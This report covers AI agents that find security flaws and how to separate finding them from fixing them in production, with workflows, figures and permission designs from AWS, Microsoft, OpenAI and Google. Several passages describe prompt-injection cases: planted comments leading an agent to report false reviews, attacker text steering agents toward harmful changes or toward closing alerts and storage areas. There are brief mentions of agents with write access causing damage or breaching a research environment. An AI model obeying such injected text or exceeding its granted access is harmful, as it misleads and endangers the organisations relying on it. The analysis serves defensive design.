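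A flaw the agent overlooks may be harder to detect, because nothing visible happens. If the agent believes a comment saying that somebody has already reviewed the open storage area, the invoices stay public. The company may be worse off than if it had never run the agent, because it now believes that somebody has checked. Meta classes false information in an agent's response as one of the less serious results of prompt injection. That is reasonable for a travel assistant but not for a vulnerability reader, whose report is the whole reason to run it. A conventional scanner is a useful backup, since a fixed check for public storage areas ignores comments.

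When an attacker tricks an agent into recommending a harmful change, as in the attack on AIOps agents, the outcome depends on whether the reviewer accepts it. Suppose the attacker's text persuades the agent in 90% of attempts, as in Pasquini and colleagues' trials, and the reviewer accepts one in ten harmful recommendations. Each attempt then leads to a harmful change 9% of the time, compared with up to 90% for an agent that acts alone. After ten independent attempts, the attacker would still have a 61% chance of at least one success. A real reviewer might grow suspicious after seeing the same odd advice several times, or might stop reading closely after a hundred sensible recommendations.

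If an actuator applies every recommendation automatically, no one reviews a fix before it reaches production. Where a person does approve fixes, they should check each one against something the attacker can't write to. For example, if a report recommends installing a web server from a new source, the engineer can first look up the supplier's own installation instructions.

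## How findings reach a fix, and what the separation costs

When an agent can't fix the vulnerabilities it finds, each finding has to go to a person or system that can, and the vulnerability stays open in the meantime. How long it stays open depends on how many handoffs there are and how many findings are waiting at each one.

### One finding, from report to repair

Suppose the reader finds that the storage area with the customer invoices is open to everyone. A company that keeps finding and fixing apart might handle it like this:

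| Step | Who acts | What authority passes |
|---|---|---|
| Record the finding | Reader | None, since the report is only a claim |
| Triage | Security engineer | The claim becomes work that the billing team has to do |
| Draft a change | Drafting agent | None, since it writes only to a draft copy |
| Test the change | Test program, in staging | None |
| Approve | Billing engineer | The draft becomes an instruction to the actuator |
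| Deploy | Actuator | None, but it uses its right to change production |
| Examine again | Reader | None, but the security engineer can close the finding if the result is good |
| Roll back, if needed | Actuator | The billing engineer authorises it to restore the old setting |

The record should let someone who never saw the reader's session check the claim. It should include the storage area's unique identifier, the exact access rule, when the reader saw the rule, and a way to reproduce the problem. It should also list what the reader couldn't check and what result would show that a fix had worked.

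In triage, the security engineer decides whether the finding is real and new, how urgent it is, and who has to fix it. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes how much work this took when the company searched its own systems for vulnerabilities. The agents' early severity ratings were too broad and varied with the agents' instructions. The company stopped sending findings to teams until it got better at spotting duplicates, which made up 37% of the total. Finding the right team was also difficult at first, but after improvements teams accepted 90.6% of the assignments.

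The drafting agent then writes a change that removes public access. Tests in staging show that the change breaks the direct links to invoices in the company's emails to customers. The read-only agent had no reason to look at those emails. The drafting agent adds a second change that makes the links work for a limited time without making the storage area public.

The billing engineer must approve this exact change, because otherwise somebody could alter it after the approval. AWS's *ApprovalAction* describes how the DevOps Agent, AWS's agent for running cloud systems, links each approval to the one paused tool call it was requested for. The actuator should also check that the access rule is still the one in the record. If an engineer has edited the rule, the actuator should stop and send the finding back, because nobody has tested the change against the new rule.

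Once the actuator has deployed the change, the reader checks the live settings again and a separate program tries to fetch an invoice from outside. This step is easy to skip because the ticket already looks finished. When OpenAI checked, it found that some fixes its engineers had merged (accepted into the main copy of the code) weren't running on its machines. It now keeps a finding open if the check fails or is inconclusive, but it hasn't let software reopen closed findings automatically, because a fix that is still on its way to some machines would look like one that failed.

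Rolling back a security fix restores the vulnerability along with the service. If the new links fail and customers can't get their invoices, the billing engineer may have to choose between an outage and a leak. A rollback should reopen the finding at once, and the company should decide in advance who may order one.

### When findings arrive faster than reviewers clear them

If a read-only agent sends 40 findings a week to a team that can review 25, the queue grows by 15 findings a week.

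| Arrangement | Findings reaching reviewers each week | Most they can clear | Backlog after 12 weeks | Wait for a finding that arrives then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 40 | 25 | 180 | 7.2 weeks |
| The agent finds twice as many | 80 | 25 | 660 | 26.4 weeks |
| A program removes duplicates first (37%) | 25.2 | 25 | 2 | Less than a day |
| A tested patch with each finding cuts review time by 40% | 40 | 42 | 0 | Almost none |

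An agent that is better at finding vulnerabilities makes the wait much longer. Removing duplicates or attaching a tested patch nearly eliminates the wait, and neither gives the agent any right to change production. But the cases in the last two rows have almost no spare capacity, so a busy week would still create a queue.

The team can also review the worst findings first. If four of the 40 are critical, those hardly wait, but the others share the remaining 21 review slots and their wait grows to 8.6 weeks. This works only if the team can recognise the critical findings, which is hard when an attack path combines several settings that each look harmless.

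The British NCSC's *10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities* (2026) covers the risk of such a backlog. According to Digital Watch's summary, finding vulnerabilities doesn't automatically improve security and could make it worse if a team has no process for managing, prioritising and fixing them. The example suggests this could happen because engineers who spend their week sorting reports have less time to install updates for flaws that attackers already use, and because a longer backlog gives an attacker more reports to steal.

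The NCSC would rather organisations fix exploitable flaws than count the flaws they find. More than 40,000 vulnerabilities entered the public CVE register in 2025, but the US cyber security agency CISA added only about 400, equal to roughly 1% of that number, to its list of those that attackers had newly exploited. A company's own misconfigurations appear on neither list, so it has to judge those for itself.

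Separate teams can keep up with the findings if triage is good. In the UK government exercise, departments used their existing processes to patch the critical and high-risk issues they judged exploitable. They fixed all the critical weaknesses among their 407 findings, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

### The case for letting one agent do both

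Time matters most after a supplier publishes a fix, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw. Lbath and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Claude Mythos Preview wrote working browser exploits from public fixes within hours. In another, the open-weight GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six releases of Firefox using only what was public at the time of each release. Organisations respond much more slowly. According to Verizon figures cited by Lbath and colleagues, they had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. If a company's reader notices an outdated program on Monday and the update waits until Friday for approval, attackers have most of a week to exploit the flaw.

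Keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready may also protect less than it used to. An older estimate was that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used on many websites, within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed publication date. One case doesn't establish a new rate, but it shows what can happen when many people search the same code with similar tools.

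There are also far more vulnerabilities to fix. Lbath and colleagues count 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Paganini (2026), in *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*, reports that the NCSC expects a "patch wave" of urgent updates.

Each handoff also loses information. An agent that reproduces a flaw identifies the request that triggered it and the line of code that failed, but the next person often has to work this out again. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* lists these repeated investigations and findings that wait for an owner as common causes of delay. An attacker's agent doesn't have to find an owner or wait for approval.

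The best numbers on this side of the argument are the shares of reports that led to a fix, which Lbath and colleagues grouped by how the reports reached the owner of the code:

| Route | Programme | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the owner's workflow | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| Curated reports to outside maintainers | Project Zero | 376 | 93% |
| | Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
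| | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 58% |
| Bulk reports to outside maintainers | syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| | Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
| | Anthropic, reviewed by a firm first | 1,871 | 25% |
| | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |
| | XBOW on HackerOne | 1,060 | 12% |

Three vendors that scanned their own code shipped many times more fixes than before. Lbath and colleagues conclude that discovery with language models seems to help most when it is done by the people who make the fix. They warn that the programmes differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports, so the route from finding to fix may not explain the whole difference. Maintainers have had less time to deal with the newer reports.

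### What OpenAI and Google have built

The Defense Factory is OpenAI's system for continuously finding and fixing vulnerabilities. It grew out of an internal emergency in which more than 250 people worked across over 100 service areas and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Agents inventory systems, look for flaws, try to reproduce them in temporary isolated environments, find the owner, and write a patch. They then test the patch on a running copy of the service to check that it removes the flaw and that the service still behaves normally.

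Agents wrote all the patches, and OpenAI reports that teams rolled back 0.53% of them. That is a good result, but people reviewed changes before deployment, so the figure reflects the work of both agents and reviewers. It is also a better measure of harmful fixes than of ineffective ones, because a patch that does nothing can stay in production for months without anyone complaining. OpenAI doesn't say how many fixes there were or how much faster they arrived.

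Only 19.5% of the findings reproduced at runtime, and the false-positive rate after this check was 0.81%. The other findings weren't necessarily false. OpenAI had to learn to distinguish a flaw that didn't reproduce from a test that couldn't run properly, for example because a component was missing. An agent that fixed everything it suspected would have made many changes on much weaker evidence.

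Google's CodeMender finds flaws in source code and writes patches for them. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the tool's developers as saying they had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. The figure counts only successes, so it doesn't show how many patches maintainers turned down.

Google has since connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its service that feeds malformed input to open-source programs to make them crash. According to Google's *From finding to fixing*, the combined system looks for the root cause of a crash and tries to deliver a finished patch instead of only a report. Google also sells a version of CodeMender to companies. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* says that in this version, language models check that a patch leaves existing functions intact before developers review, approve and apply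 it.

So neither company has given a single agent the authority to both find a flaw and change production on its own. OpenAI says it expanded how much work agents could do "separately from what they were allowed to change". These systems are good evidence that finding and fixing flaws belong in one workflow, but they don't show that both need the same permissions.

### Whether the delay has become more dangerous

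Lbath and colleagues examined public records and found no clear change in how soon attacks start after disclosure. Attacks should be starting sooner if attackers were already turning fixes into exploits as quickly as in the demonstrations. Among vulnerabilities that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record, the median time from record to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The median time from record to public exploit code rose to five days in 2026, from one or two days between 2020 and 2025.

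The time to fix has been just as stable. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports on to vendors, gives them 120 days to release a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, the median time to fix, among fixed cases, was between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. The median rose to 148 days in the latest quarter, but that quarter includes only 28 fixed cases. In 2026, Chrome took 36 to 45 days to fix bugs reported by outsiders, and 16 to 26 days if the report named an AI system as the finder.

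These medians are less reassuring than they look. The Zero Day Initiative's figure includes only cases that were fixed, so reports that vendors ignored don't affect it. The security company Mandiant measures the mean time from a patch to the first observed attack. That time fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software, and to an estimated minus seven days in 2025. The negative figure means that the average attack began before a patch existed, so installing patches faster wouldn't have stopped it.

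Lbath and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the stable records. The first is that defenders have absorbed many more findings without slowing down. The second is that attackers aren't yet using these systems at scale, or aren't using them in ways that the records capture. If the second is right, the records could change quickly. A company would be unwise to assume that a delay of several weeks is safe just because attackers haven't exploited it yet.

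The figures also concern published software flaws, while a read-only agent in production often finds misconfigurations. Attackers can find an open storage area by looking for it, without a published fix to study. Speed matters for both kinds of finding, but the evidence doesn't establish how many hours a company can safely wait to fix either.

For agents that also write fixes, the larger gap in the evidence is about the quality of those fixes. Repair is the least measured of the tasks that Lbath and colleagues assessed. On a benchmark, a language model judging patches agreed with a careful human reading 85% of the time. If it were that accurate on a company's own systems, it would misjudge about one patch in seven, too many for it to be the only check on important changes. That risk is harder to accept because agents with write access have already done damage.

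The fix rates don't support shared permissions either. Maintainers outside the team behind Big Sleep, Google's vulnerability-finding agent, fixed 94% of its reports even though it couldn't change their code. Like OSS-Fuzz, Big Sleep delivers findings in a form and at a rate that the owners can handle. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme in which engineers help to write patches and review findings before maintainers see them. Maintainers have fixed only 24% of its reports, but according to Lbath and colleagues they merged 69% of its patches. The easier flaws may have received patches first, but the difference fits the idea that maintainers lack finished fixes more than warnings.

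A company can have one agent find a flaw and draft the patch, so that no knowledge is lost between the two steps, and still give the right to deploy to someone else. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman urges defenders to move at "turbo speed" but also expects least privilege and safe deployment to matter more than ever. The remaining drawback is the time testing, approval and deployment take, which a company can reduce without removing approval from every change.

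### Arrangements in between

Four arrangements sit between a pure reader and an agent that may change anything:

| Arrangement | What the agent may change | Who approves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes only | A draft copy | A person, for every change | CodeMender, Defense Factory |
| Pre-approved reversible fixes | Production, from a short list of changes | A person, once for each kind of change | Azure SRE Agent in Autonomous mode, with narrow roles |
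| Temporary rights for one change | Production, for one operation | A person, each time | AWS DevOps Agent |
| Autonomy widened after a record of success | More of production over time | A person who reviews the record | Azure SRE Agent, moving from Review to Autonomous mode |

The AWS and Microsoft products both start with read access and add the right to act separately. Their permission settings are therefore useful examples, even though the products are operations agents and don't look for vulnerabilities.

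Letting the agent only propose changes keeps it from changing production directly, but every fix has to wait for a reviewer. The wait is reasonable for a change to application code but frustrating when the fix would close off a storage area that anyone can read.

Pre-approved fixes suit that second case. The company could let an actuator remove public access from any storage area as soon as the reader reports it, while the billing team works on a permanent fix. The change is easy to undo, but customers who needed an invoice that morning will still have missed it. An attacker might trick the reader into reporting the storage area that holds the company's public website images, and the actuator would then take them offline. The actuator should have a list of storage areas that are meant to be public and a limit on how many it may close in an hour.

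Microsoft describes a similar arrangement for its Azure SRE Agent. In Autonomous mode, pre-approved sub-agents act on their own, which Microsoft recommends for repeatable tasks. But Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* says that the agent can run any action available through Azure's command line, and may respond to the same symptom with a restart one day and extra capacity the next. A company that wants to limit the agent to a short list of changes has to enforce that list through the permissions of the agent's account.

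### Temporary rights at AWS and Microsoft

Until 25 August 2026, AWS's DevOps Agent had read-only access. AWS still advises customers to give the agent's investigation roles only the read permissions they need. Customers register a separate action role for making changes. AWS provides a ready-made policy for that role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, meant for changes that an operator has approved.

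Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, found that the ready-made policy allows nearly everything except actions in services that manage identities, credentials and accounts. But AWS uses this policy only as an upper limit. When an operator approves a change, the agent receives temporary credentials with a session policy that covers only that operation and the resources involved. The agent can do only what both policies allow, so its effective permissions are narrow. The customer can also replace the ready-made policy with a narrower one, which would still limit the agent if AWS made a mistake in the session policy.

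AWS builds session policies only from its own list of supported actions. Even if the operator approves, it won't let the agent delete resources such as servers or databases, alter a permissions boundary, or pass a role to another service, which might then do things the agent can't.

Takayama tested the agent on two staged faults. In the first, he removed the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent produced a repair plan but couldn't restore the rule because that action wasn't on the supported list. In the second, the application had lost its route to the internet. The agent asked to add the route, Takayama approved the request with a button, and the application recovered. Two demonstrations are little evidence of reliability, but they show that the limits apply regardless of what the agent plans, and that a person may still have to make a simple repair by hand.

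Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has two permission levels, Reader and Privileged. *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* explains that when a Reader agent needs to make a change, it asks an administrator and temporarily uses that administrator's permissions, then returns to its own account when the operation is complete. In an example from Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, the agent drafts a plan, can't carry it out, and waits for a manager with administrator rights to approve it. A Privileged agent has its own write permissions, so its run mode determines whether it has to ask.

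Reader isn't quite read-only, however, because at both levels the agent's account also receives a role that can acknowledge and close alerts and change monitoring settings across a whole subscription, Azure's unit for grouping a customer's resources. That role suits an agent that handles alerts, but it is dangerous for one that looks for vulnerabilities, because an attacker who misled the agent could have it close the alert that would have exposed the attack.

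In both products, the same agent reads the logs and asks for temporary rights. If hostile text in the logs prompts a request, someone can catch it only at the approval step.

### How long a record of success should be

Microsoft suggests that customers start in Review mode, where a person approves each action, and move to Autonomous mode once they are confident in the pattern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that OpenAI similarly advises expanding automation gradually, starting with read-only scans and reviewing alerts.

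It can take longer than a team expects to become confident that an agent's changes are safe. If the agent makes n independent changes and none does harm, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n. Showing that fewer than one change in 200 does harm therefore takes about 600 harmless changes in a row, or more than a year at ten a week. For a fix that is easy to undo, the team might accept a rate of one in 20, which takes only about 60 changes, or six weeks.

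An agent's track record applies only to the kind of change that produced it. Sixty successful closures of storage areas don't show that the agent can change database permissions safely, and the count must restart when the model or its instructions change. The record must also be based on the agent's own proposals, before any corrections by a reviewer. If the reviewer repaired five of the 60, the agent's rate of bad proposals was about 8%, even though none of the bad ones reached production.
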